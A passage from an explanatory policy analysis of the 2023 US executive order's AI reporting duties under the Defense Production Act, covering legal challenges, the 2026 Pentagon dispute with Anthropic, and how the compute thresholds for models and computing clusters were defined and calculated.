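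Mehra suggested that the government could reduce the risk by presenting a new order as a response to foreign threats, because courts have given presidents more room in foreign affairs. That advice looks less safe since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which also concerned foreign relations. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the ruling as a use of the major questions doctrine.

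In June 2024, between the January survey and the proposed rule, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. After the ruling, judges would decide for themselves what "national defense" and "industry studies" meant, and BIS could no longer expect them to adopt its reading merely because it was reasonable.

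This did only limited damage to the government's position. The Court also said in *Loper Bright* that Congress can still give agencies room for judgment, and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. Section 705 uses that word and adds "in his discretion". A judge would therefore probably have defined the limits of an industry study independently, then left officials some freedom to choose questions within them. Ward also reports law professor Kristen Eichensehr's view that courts may continue to give weight to the executive branch's judgments on national security.

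In a lawsuit, neither side would have had much precedent to cite. Ward quotes a description of DPA case law as "near non-existent", and Baker found that most of the leading cases dated from the 1950s. Ward worried mainly that this uncertainty would encourage companies to sue, and that years of litigation could delay a wartime mobilization even if the government won. A developer facing a questionnaire had less reason to sue, because answering was a small burden by comparison and a lawsuit would have drawn attention to the secrets it wanted to protect.

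### Speech, privacy and property

The Constitution might have barred the reporting even if the statute allowed it. In 2021 Baker listed six challenges he thought companies were likely to bring if the government used the DPA on AI in new ways. Two were that the use went beyond national defense and that it did not follow the statute and regulations. Three relied on the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The last was desuetude, the idea that a legal power can lapse through long disuse. That challenge would have had little chance against section 705, because BIS uses it regularly.

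The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies routinely have to give officials facts, for instance in tax returns, and who holds a model's weights or where a cluster is located are similar facts. A requirement to state an opinion is more open to legal challenge. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a block on part of a California law that required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children, partly because the law forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. The red-team test results covered by the 2023 order were mostly factual, so a requirement to report them would have been harder to challenge than a question about how dangerous a company believed its model to be.

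NTU called the reporting a violation of developers' "privacy and property rights", though it did not cite a constitutional provision or a case. The concern is reasonable. Information about a model's design and weaknesses is valuable partly because competitors do not have it, and a government database of it would attract spies. BIS said it would treat everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705(d). This largely meets the legal objection, because a trade secret keeps most of its value if the government does not reveal it, but spies could still steal the information. Baker had already suggested that Congress or the president might set cybersecurity standards for information collected under the DPA.

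NTU also called the order a "backdoor licensing regime" that would make the executive branch a gatekeeper for AI. This was wrong about section 4.2(a), which did not require developers to get approval for anything. NTU's warning that a later administration could use the DPA to restrict AI further, according to its own preferences, is more plausible.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

A later administration threatened to use the DPA on an AI company, though it did so to remove restrictions on military use. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract prohibited the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the act unless the company accepted the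 Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the next day that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. He thought the 2023 order "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. The company would find it harder to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, because the government had already applied it to AI developers. But a demand is not lawful just because the act covers AI, and President Biden had used only the power to gather information. No court had approved the 2023 order, so it was a precedent only in the sense that a president had applied the act to AI developers before.

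Rozenshtein distinguished the Title I powers by how much each would change what a company sells. The priority power, which in Anthropic's case would give the government the same Claude service before other customers, is well established. The powers to force a company into a new contract and to allocate its services on the president's conditions are largely untested, and the executive branch has barely used allocation since the Korean War.

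If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was requesting an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. A Commerce regulation that normally lets companies reject orders for items they do not supply gave Anthropic some support. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government, although neither side was certain to win.

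A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety behavior would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Such a demand would also have raised a stronger First Amendment claim than reporting does. If choices about how to train a model count as expression, which courts have not settled, the government would have been forcing the company to express values it rejects.

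The difference between asking and commanding matters to the earlier dispute because a developer that answered BIS's questions still decided what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms, while under Title I the government could take some of those decisions away. Rozenshtein observed that Republicans had called the milder use overreach, and that Hegseth was now threatening a far more coercive one. The threat also undercut NTU's claim that AI had little to do with defense, since compelling a company to supply its model makes sense only if the military needs it.

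NTU and Mehra could fairly reply that the episode confirms their fear of an expanding DPA. But the 2023 order did not create the power that Hegseth threatened to use. Title I already covered "services" and "facilities", so he could have made the same threat if President Biden had never signed the order.

The deadline passed without a DPA order. The administration instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged those measures in court.

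H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA, would make a similar threat harder to carry out. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would not limit the government's questions under section 705 to emergencies.

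## Which models had to be reported

The 2023 order contained two tests that bear on whether a developer had to report a model, and people often confuse them. The definition of a dual-use foundation model concerns a model's characteristics and capabilities. The technical conditions that were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own concern only the amount of computation used in training and, for one group of models, the type of data.

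### The definition and the technical conditions

Under section 3(k) of the Biden administration's order, a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that:

- learned from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision, which means learning by predicting some parts of the data from others, without labels that people have added;
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters (another name for weights);
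- works across a wide range of contexts;
- performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or could easily be modified to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not take a model outside the definition. A model that could help someone make nerve agents counts even if the chatbot built on it refuses to discuss them.

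This definition would have been hard to use as a reporting test. "Tens of billions" is imprecise, and "broad data" cannot be measured. The capability requirement is the hardest to apply because nobody can test a model before it exists. Even after training, the developer would have been the first to judge its own model. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that some leading companies had reported finding no dangerous capabilities in their models. A company that believed this could have concluded that it had no dual-use foundation model and nothing to report.

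Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, the order required companies to report any model trained using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower.

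The order does not make clear whether a model had to both meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model and exceed a compute threshold. Section 4.2(a) concerns potential dual-use foundation models, so one could read the thresholds as selecting the largest of those. But the phrase "any model" suggests that compute alone was enough. The difference mattered little for chatbots, since a language model trained with 10^26 operations would almost certainly have been large and general. It could have mattered for a weather model trained with that much compute, which would have learned from narrow data and posed no obvious danger.

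Whether a model above the threshold also had to meet the full definition of a "dual-use foundation model" mattered more for biology. A model trained only on protein sequences does not clearly count as trained on broad data or as useful across a wide range of contexts, and it can pass 10^23 operations with fewer than ten billion parameters. If such a model also had to meet the full definition, the biological threshold would have covered very little. The thresholds are therefore probably better read as sufficient by themselves, although section 4.2(a) still required reports about "dual-use foundation models".

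### Reporting before training

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The word "potential" was needed because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained. "Demonstrating an intent" extended the duty to companies that had not yet begun development.

The order did not define either phrase. Reserving tens of thousands of chips for a particular training run presumably demonstrated an intent, but a chief executive telling investors that the company hoped to build much larger models someday probably did not. The order gave little guidance on cases in between, such as a company with a budget and a draft design but no start date.

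The interim threshold fits poorly with this early duty because it refers to a model that "was trained". Under a strict reading, a company would not have had to report anything until its training run passed 10^26 operations. But section 4.2(a) also required information about "planned" training and about the security of the training process, and security information is most useful while the company can still make improvements. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to the number of operations a company expected to use. BIS took roughly this approach in its January 2024 survey, which went to companies planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models as well as those already doing so.

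The order required red-team test results only for a "developed" model, so a company could have had to describe its plans and security measures months before it had any results.

In its proposed rule, BIS replaced the vague idea of intent with a fixed period. A company would have had to notify BIS of any run above the threshold that it planned to conduct within six months. For example, a notification due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. The fixed period was clearer, but it gave the government less warning of projects that take longer to prepare.

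### Calculating training compute

Neither the order nor the proposed rule gave a method for calculating the total. Heim and Koessler pointed out that no standard method existed. For language models, developers commonly use the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is about how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. To process a token, the computer multiplies roughly every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. The computer then makes a second pass, backward through the model, to work out how each parameter should change. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as those that compare tokens with one another.

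The formula works well for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the model with 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows where a leading model stood while the order was in force. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens in pre-training. This gives

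6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which matches the total Meta published. The model was therefore at 38% of the 10^26 threshold. To find how much data would have taken a model of the same size to the threshold, divide:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 41 × 10^12 tokens.

To reach the reporting threshold, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as it used. Meta's published compute total covers only pre-training. Heim and Koessler knew of no large model whose fine-tuning had used more than about 14% of its pre-training compute, and adding that much would raise Llama's total to only 4.3 × 10^25 operations.

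The definition's minimum of "tens of billions of parameters" had little practical effect on models near the 10^26 threshold, because any language model trained with that many operations on a realistic amount of data in 2024 would have had far more parameters than the minimum. By the same formula, a model with 20 billion parameters would have needed more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, over 50 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

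Parameter count is also a poor substitute for compute. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on 120 times as many tokens (36 trillion). *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, estimates that this training took 3.7 × 10^23 operations. That is slightly more than GPT-3 used.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so *UberWeb* counts only those "active" parameters when it applies the formula. If a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and learns from 15 trillion tokens, its training takes about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would give 9 × 10^25. The full trillion would count under the dual-use definition, which refers to the parameters a model "contains". Llama 3.1 405B needs no adjustment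 because Meta chose a dense design, which uses all the parameters for every token.

### What counts as one operation

The formula uses 6 because it treats a multiply-and-add as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would use 3 instead. Llama 3.1 405B would then come to 1.9 × 10^25 operations and would need twice as much data, 82 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold.

The choice of convention would not have changed the outcome for Llama. It would have for a model of the same size trained on 60 trillion tokens, which would have used about 1.5 × 10^26 operations under the usual convention and 7.3 × 10^25 under the other. In general, a model whose total is between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 under the usual convention had to be reported only if that convention applied.

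The order left unclear how to count operations. It defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, where an assignment means storing a value. Read literally, this could make the calculation D = A × B + C three operations: a multiplication, an addition and the storing of D. But one could argue for fewer, because many chips perform the multiplication and addition with a single instruction. The proposed rule would have required the industry's usual count of two.

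Even the proposed rule left other choices open. Developers sometimes save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. If they recalculate everything from the first pass, training takes about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. BIS did not specify whether to count the repeated work. It also did not adjust for precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counted the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, although the first needs much less circuitry and energy.

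Heim and Koessler thought the exact method was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of two changes when the largest models cross a threshold by only about six months. That is a fair point about policy, but a company near a threshold would still have wanted a definite answer. It probably risked little by choosing a reasonable method in good faith, since the criminal penalty under section 705 applies only to willful failures.

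### From "any model" to "any training run"

The order applied its 10^26 threshold to models. BIS's proposed rule kept the number but would have covered a company "conducting any AI model training run" above it.

| Subject | The 2023 order | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the 10^26 threshold measures | Operations used to train a model | Operations used in a training run |
| Role of the dual-use definition | Describes the models that companies must report on | Absent from the trigger, but used in the follow-up questions |
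| Future models | Companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" them | Runs planned within six months |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Counts as training |
| One multiply-and-add | Not specified | Two operations |
| Mainly biological models | Threshold of 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |

Dropping the dual-use definition from the trigger settled whether a model had to pass both tests. A company would not have needed to decide whether its model was dangerous before notifying BIS. But the rule would have covered some harmless models, such as the very large weather model. Its developer would have had to notify BIS and then answer questions, many of them about dual-use foundation models, which it did not have. However, one group of questions also covered "activities or risks" of concern to national security, and BIS did not limit those to models that met the definition.

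BIS was not fully consistent about the change. It wrote in the introduction to the rule that a "dual-use foundation model training run" would trigger reporting, and that it intended the requirements to apply to dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions, but the proposed regulation refers to "any AI model". A court would normally follow the regulation where its wording is clear, but a company could have used the introduction to argue that BIS never meant to include weather models. BIS could easily have fixed this in a final rule.

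### Fine-tuning and divided training

The order does not mention fine-tuning when it sets the threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) concluded that it was unclear whether computation used for fine-tuning counted toward it. They contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation and sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for a stricter set of duties. The Act's introductory text lists fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data among the activities to include.

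Heim and Koessler argued for counting pre-training alone. They wrote that researchers had established the link between compute and performance mainly for pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so counting fine-tuning would make a company keep recalculating its total and perhaps keep reporting it. The argument that fine-tuning adds little compute has weakened since 2024, because some developers now spend much more of their compute on reinforcement learning after pre-training. Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They wanted regulators to allow for this when choosing the threshold, instead of adding the extra operations to each model's total.

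As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They based the figure on a published scaling law, a formula that relates compute to a model's error. Under that law, about 14.4% more compute reduces the error by 2%, which they judged to be the smallest improvement reliably distinguishable from chance. Their rule would exclude routine adjustments but include a large second round of training. This is a sensible way to separate the two, but the formula describes extra pre-training, and fine-tuning on carefully chosen data may improve some abilities with far less compute.

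BIS defined training in the proposed rule as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and expressly included fine-tuning. But the threshold applied to each run, which left it unclear how to count a model trained in stages. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then later trains it further with another 5 × 10^25. Under the order, the natural reading is that the model "was trained using" 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the duty applies. Under the proposed rule, the duty applies only if the two stages count as one run. The definition supports either view, since the whole sequence and each stage are both processes by which the model learns. BIS could have removed the doubt by adding the word "cumulative", as the EU did.

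The order distinguished AI models from AI systems, which can include several models and other software, and it set the threshold for models. If a company trained three separate models with 5 × 10^25 operations each and sold them as one product, none of them would cross the threshold under either text.

The change from models to runs had a clear advantage when one firm fine-tuned another's model. Suppose a large developer trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and released the weights, and a small firm then fine-tuned it to answer questions about tax law. The small firm's version would also be a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the order's wording could have required the small firm to report too. Under the proposed rule, the small firm would not have had to report, because its own run was tiny. The order's wording could have affected many firms. At the end of 2024, Hugging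 Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

The reporting rule works less well when the original model is just below the threshold. If one firm trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 10^25, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, but neither firm's own run exceeded 10^26. The order's wording would have covered the second firm's model, but that firm might not have known it, since many developers do not publish their training compute.

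Neither text dealt with distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. The new model benefits from the computation that went into the older one, but an ordinary count leaves that computation out. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators account for this saving in computation, which they estimated could be as much as tenfold. Doing so would have made the calculation much less certain, especially if the older model belonged to another company.

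### Models trained on biological data

The biological threshold applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The order does not define this phrase, though it defines related terms such as "omics" and "synthetic biology". Sequence data presumably means the letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. A language model trained on every published virology paper would have learned a lot about biology, but from ordinary text, so the general threshold of 10^26 would have applied to it.

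The word "primarily" is harder to interpret. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations. If 55% of the tokens represented protein sequences and the rest were text, the model would probably have been above the biological threshold, and its developer would have had to report it. At 45%, the threshold would probably have been 10^26, more than 800 times the compute the developer used.

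The share also depends on the unit of measurement. A protein model often treats each amino acid, written as one letter, as a token, while a token of English text averages about four characters. In the model with 55% protein tokens, more than three quarters of the characters would therefore be text. The order gave no reason to prefer tokens, characters or the compute spent on each kind of data. Tokens would have been the easiest choice because developers already count them.

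The thresholds are also hard to apply to models trained in stages. Suppose a developer trains a general language model with 10^25 operations and then trains it on DNA and protein sequences with another 2 × 10^23. The biological stage used twice the biological threshold but only 2% of the total compute. On the natural reading, the developer would have had nothing to report, because the finished model was not trained primarily on biological data and was too small for the general threshold. Yet this model might have concerned the government more than one trained only on sequences, since it could also explain its results to an amateur in plain English.

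BIS did not try to answer these questions in the proposed rule. It wrote that a separate survey would address biological models, and it left the 10^23 figure out of the proposed regulation.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biological models. They distinguished specialized tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, from language models trained on many biological sequences, such as ESM3. For the specialized tools, there was less evidence that more compute reliably brought greater abilities, and data quality mattered more. These tools also need about one-hundredth as much compute as general models, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover many developers. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold might work better for the biological language models, but the evidence on those models was also thin.

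### Why 10^26 and 10^23

The order gives no reason for either number where it sets them, and BIS gave none in its proposed rule. The closest thing to an official explanation of 10^26 came from a senior administration official whom CIO Dive quoted when President Biden signed the order. The official's understanding was that the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market" and was mainly meant for the next generation of models. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) reported that the people behind such rules saw the number as an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from their successors.

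Both articles wrongly describe the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, when it was 10^26 operations in total. A machine that fast would reach the total in one second, and its speed would be a million times the order's threshold for computing clusters.

Estimates of GPT-4's training compute help explain how an official might have arrived at 10^26. OpenAI has not published the total, but Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* cited a rumored figure of about 2 × 10^25 operations, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) listed an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25. If these figures are roughly right, 10^26 was the lowest power of ten above the training compute of the leading model of the time. A threshold of 10^25 would have included GPT-4, and 10^27 would have been about 50 times GPT-4's total. This fits the official's account, but no published document shows that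 anyone in the administration reasoned this way.

Both Understanding AI and *Data-Centric AI Governance* call the threshold arbitrary. That is fair if it means nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by KSL, went further, arguing that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, replied that compute was by general consensus the best measure available. His reply defends using compute but does not explain why the threshold should be 10^26 rather than, say, 5 × 10^25.

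There is a reasonable case for setting a threshold just above existing models, even without knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that GPT-4 could not design biological weapons but that later models might, and that such abilities would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It suggested testing every model above a threshold set between GPT-4 and its expected successor. Heim and Koessler also thought it most important to include models beyond the existing frontier, because their abilities are the hardest to predict.

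The reason for the 10^23 figure is less clear. The official quoted by CIO Dive did not mention it, and Heim and Koessler discuss the biological threshold without citing any government explanation. The "next generation" reasoning also fits it less well. According to Heim and Koessler, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024, but researchers had already estimated that one model met the biological threshold. The administration may have set a lower threshold for biology because it considered the potential harm greater, which would fit the order's emphasis on biological weapons. It may also have done so because biological models are smaller.

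The order told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, but the lack of stated reasons for them would have made this harder. If 10^26 was meant to pick out models beyond the existing frontier, it should have risen as developers trained larger models. But if it was meant to mark a level of ability that might be dangerous, it should have fallen as better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. BIS kept 10^26 in its proposal and invited comments on it, but did not say which of these purposes the number was meant to serve.

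## Which computing clusters had to be reported

The 2023 order also required reports on computing clusters, whether or not anyone had trained a large model on them. Sastry and colleagues describe the covered clusters as ones that developers could potentially use for training runs above the 10^26 threshold. A list of the clusters' owners would have shown officials who could train such a model, including companies that had announced no plans to do so.

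### The order's three conditions

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the Biden administration's order applied to any computing cluster that had:

- machines in a single datacenter;
- data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) that "transitively" connected them;
- a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

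The order does not separately define a large-scale computing cluster, so these conditions alone determined whether a cluster had to be reported. Its owner did not have to judge whether the hardware was dangerous.

"Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, A and C also count as connected. The definition needs this rule to cover large clusters, whose machines communicate through layers of switches rather than through a cable between every pair.

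Chips that train a model together repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights, so a slow network leaves them idle. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at 16 bits each, total about 6.5 trillion bits and take 65 seconds to cross a link of 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second. The order does not specify whether to measure one link or add up all the links from a machine. A machine with four links of exactly 100 Gbit/s, a standard speed for network equipment, passes the test only if the links are added together.

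The order also does not define "datacenter". Suppose a company puts 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips in each of two neighboring buildings. Together the buildings exceed 10^20 operations per second by the usual 16-bit measure, but neither does alone. The company would have had to report them only if the two buildings counted as one datacenter.

### Who had to report, and what

The duty covered companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster, whether or not they developed AI. This included cloud companies that rented out their chips, universities, and investors who bought chips to lease to others. The cluster's actual use did not matter, because the phrase "for training AI" describes what the machines can do. A cluster that only ran trained chatbots or simulated the climate still counted if it was fast enough.

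Owners had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Commerce could have asked for more, because the order introduces these items with "including". But the order did not require a cluster owner, such as a cloud company, to name its customers, describe their work or explain its security measures, unless it also developed dual-use foundation models.

Several firms may share control of a cluster. One might own the building, another might own the chips, and a third might rent all the chips for two years. The owner of the chips clearly had to report. The tenant arguably "possessed" the cluster too, and the order did not specify that one report was enough. Duplicate reports would have been a small nuisance, and the tenant's report could have been more informative than the owner's.

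The order also referred to a "potential" cluster and to people who "develop" one, which suggests that the duty to report began before the machines were running. The order did not specify whether it began with signing a contract for chips, starting construction or something later.

### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second

An owner needs to know the maximum speed of one chip to convert the threshold into a number of chips. For the version of the H100 with the fastest processor, Nvidia lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. According to a footnote in the company's datasheet, this is the speed "with sparsity", and the speed without it is half that, about 989 trillion.

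Sparsity is a shortcut for multiplying by zero. If a developer sets some of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern, the H100 can skip the multiplications that involve them. The advertised speed includes the skipped work, which is why it doubles. Developers ordinarily train large models without this pattern of zeros, so the lower speed is the more realistic one. It gives

10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips.

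Whether a cluster had to be reported also depended on precision, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. According to Nvidia (2022), going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the H100's speed.

| H100 speed used in the calculation | Trillion operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989.5 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 50,500 |
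| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |

The order does not specify a numerical precision or whether to count sparsity, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 25,000 to 101,000 H100s. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favors the chip's fastest listed speed, which gives the lower figure. But the maximum has to be "for training AI", which is a good reason to leave out sparsity.

The 8-bit speed is harder to leave out, because Nvidia designed the H100 to use 8-bit numbers in training as well as in running finished models, switching between 8 and 16 bits as needed. The more natural reading therefore probably counts the 8-bit speed, which puts the threshold at about 50,500 chips. An owner with 60,000 H100s could still have argued in good faith that it had nothing to report because its customers trained at 16 bits.

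This ambiguity affected Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus came online in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, according to a news report listed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At 16 bits and without sparsity, its maximum speed was 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the threshold, but at 8 bits it was almost twice the threshold. Musk planned to double the number of chips to 200,000, which would have put Colossus above the threshold at either precision.

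### Large models from smaller clusters

A developer could exceed the model threshold without a cluster that exceeded the cluster threshold. A cluster running continuously at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, close to what Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, the same cluster would take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

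A cluster of 20,000 H100s has a maximum speed of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, a fifth of the threshold for clusters. Training a model at 40% of that speed would take about 146 days to reach 10^26 operations. The developer would then have had to report the model, even though the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, so a cluster of this size was a realistic choice for a leading developer in 2024.

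*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the high threshold would miss some clusters able to train frontier models. It estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their maximum speed. That looks too high, because with a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip, about 38,000 would be enough. A cluster of 38,000 is below the threshold at either precision, while one of 60,000 is above it at 8 bits.

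The gap made cluster reports less useful for catching developers that failed to report a model. If officials knew of every cluster able to train such a model within a few months, they could ask each owner how it was being used. With the threshold at 10^20, they would have had to find many of those clusters some other way. A lower threshold would have fixed this, but it would also have required reports from more owners whose clusters never trained a reportable model. Heim and colleagues still thought the reports would help officials identify the companies that mattered most.

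By 2026 the largest clusters were well above the threshold. Companies are building sites that draw a gigawatt of power or more. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. Assuming the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, a one-gigawatt site could hold about 700,000 H100s, with a maximum of 7 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. This is seven times the threshold, and at 40% of the maximum the site would reach 10^26 operations in about four days. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so an actual site would probably exceed the threshold by more.

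### What the proposed rule would have changed

In its September 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register, BIS kept the figure of 10^20 but changed most of the conditions around it.

| Subject | The 2023 order | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single datacenter | No such condition |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Maximum speed | "10^20" operations per second | More than 10^20 |
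| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Precision | Not specified | Not specified |
| Trigger | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one, or planning to within six months |

Excluding sparsity removed half of the ambiguity about speed. An owner could no longer be told to use the sparse figure in Nvidia's specifications, 3,958 trillion operations per second, so the lowest possible threshold rose from about 25,000 H100s to 50,500. BIS could have removed the rest by specifying a numerical precision in a final rule, since it had asked for comments on the conditions.

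BIS gave no reason for raising the networking speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s, which falls between the speeds of two generations of equipment. In its 2022 performance comparisons, Nvidia paired the older A100 chip with a 200 Gbit/s network and the H100 with a 400 Gbit/s network. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes links of at least 400 Gbit/s as standard in modern datacenters. The change would therefore have excluded clusters built with the older networks while still covering new ones.

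The higher figure would have benefited few owners at first, because it would take about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, far more than the 100,000 chips in Colossus. It would have made it easier for the owner of a new cluster to avoid reporting by choosing a 200 Gbit/s network, but a slower network could have left expensive chips idle while data arrived.

Dropping the single-datacenter condition could have mattered more, because developers can train one model across several sites. Under the order, a company could link several sites and report none of them, as long as each stayed below 10^20 operations per second. Under the proposed rule, it would have had to count the sites together if a fast enough network connected them. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged such training technically feasible at the largest scale. Their example connects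 23 datacenters with 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable and uses 10 gigawatts in total.

For sites as large as those, the change would have made little difference. Each would use about 435 megawatts on average, enough for some 310,000 H100s on the assumption used above, so each would be reportable anyway. Only the fact that they formed one system would have gone unreported. The condition gave more protection to a company with several medium-sized sites, such as two with 60,000 H100s each.

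The wording of the proposed rule may have undone part of this change. BIS's introduction referred only to "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, but the proposed regulation kept the order's phrase "data center networking". A company could have argued that a cable between two cities is not data center networking. But if long-distance cables do count, and machines linked through other machines count as connected, a cloud company's datacenters across the country could count as a single cluster, even if nobody ever used them together.

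The rule also would not have covered sites that train together over slow connections. Rahman describes newer methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally shares compressed updates. In theory, these methods need less than 100 megabits per second, about one three-thousandth of the proposed networking threshold. A developer using them could have kept each site small enough that it had no cluster to report, but it would still have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations.

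The rule's trigger was also slightly narrower than the order's. The order plainly covered a company that already had a cluster, because the company "possessed" one. Under the rule, that company was not necessarily "coming into possession" of anything in the quarter when it had to notify BIS. The rule's introduction mentions companies that "have developed" clusters, so BIS probably did not intend to exempt existing ones, but their owners could have argued that the regulation's wording exempted them.

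The reporting requirement covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and individuals located in the United States. An American company would therefore have had to report a cluster it acquired abroad through a branch. The order specifically required reports to include a cluster's location and computing power. BIS did not mention either in its list of topics for follow-up questions, although it could have added questions about them.

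### Foreign customers of cloud companies

Section 4.2(c) of the order dealt with a different risk, that a foreign customer could rent American computers to train a model for cyberattacks. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report such customers. These companies sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning they rent out processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

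| Subject | Cluster reporting | Foreign-customer reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| Who reports | Anyone with a large enough cluster | American cloud companies |
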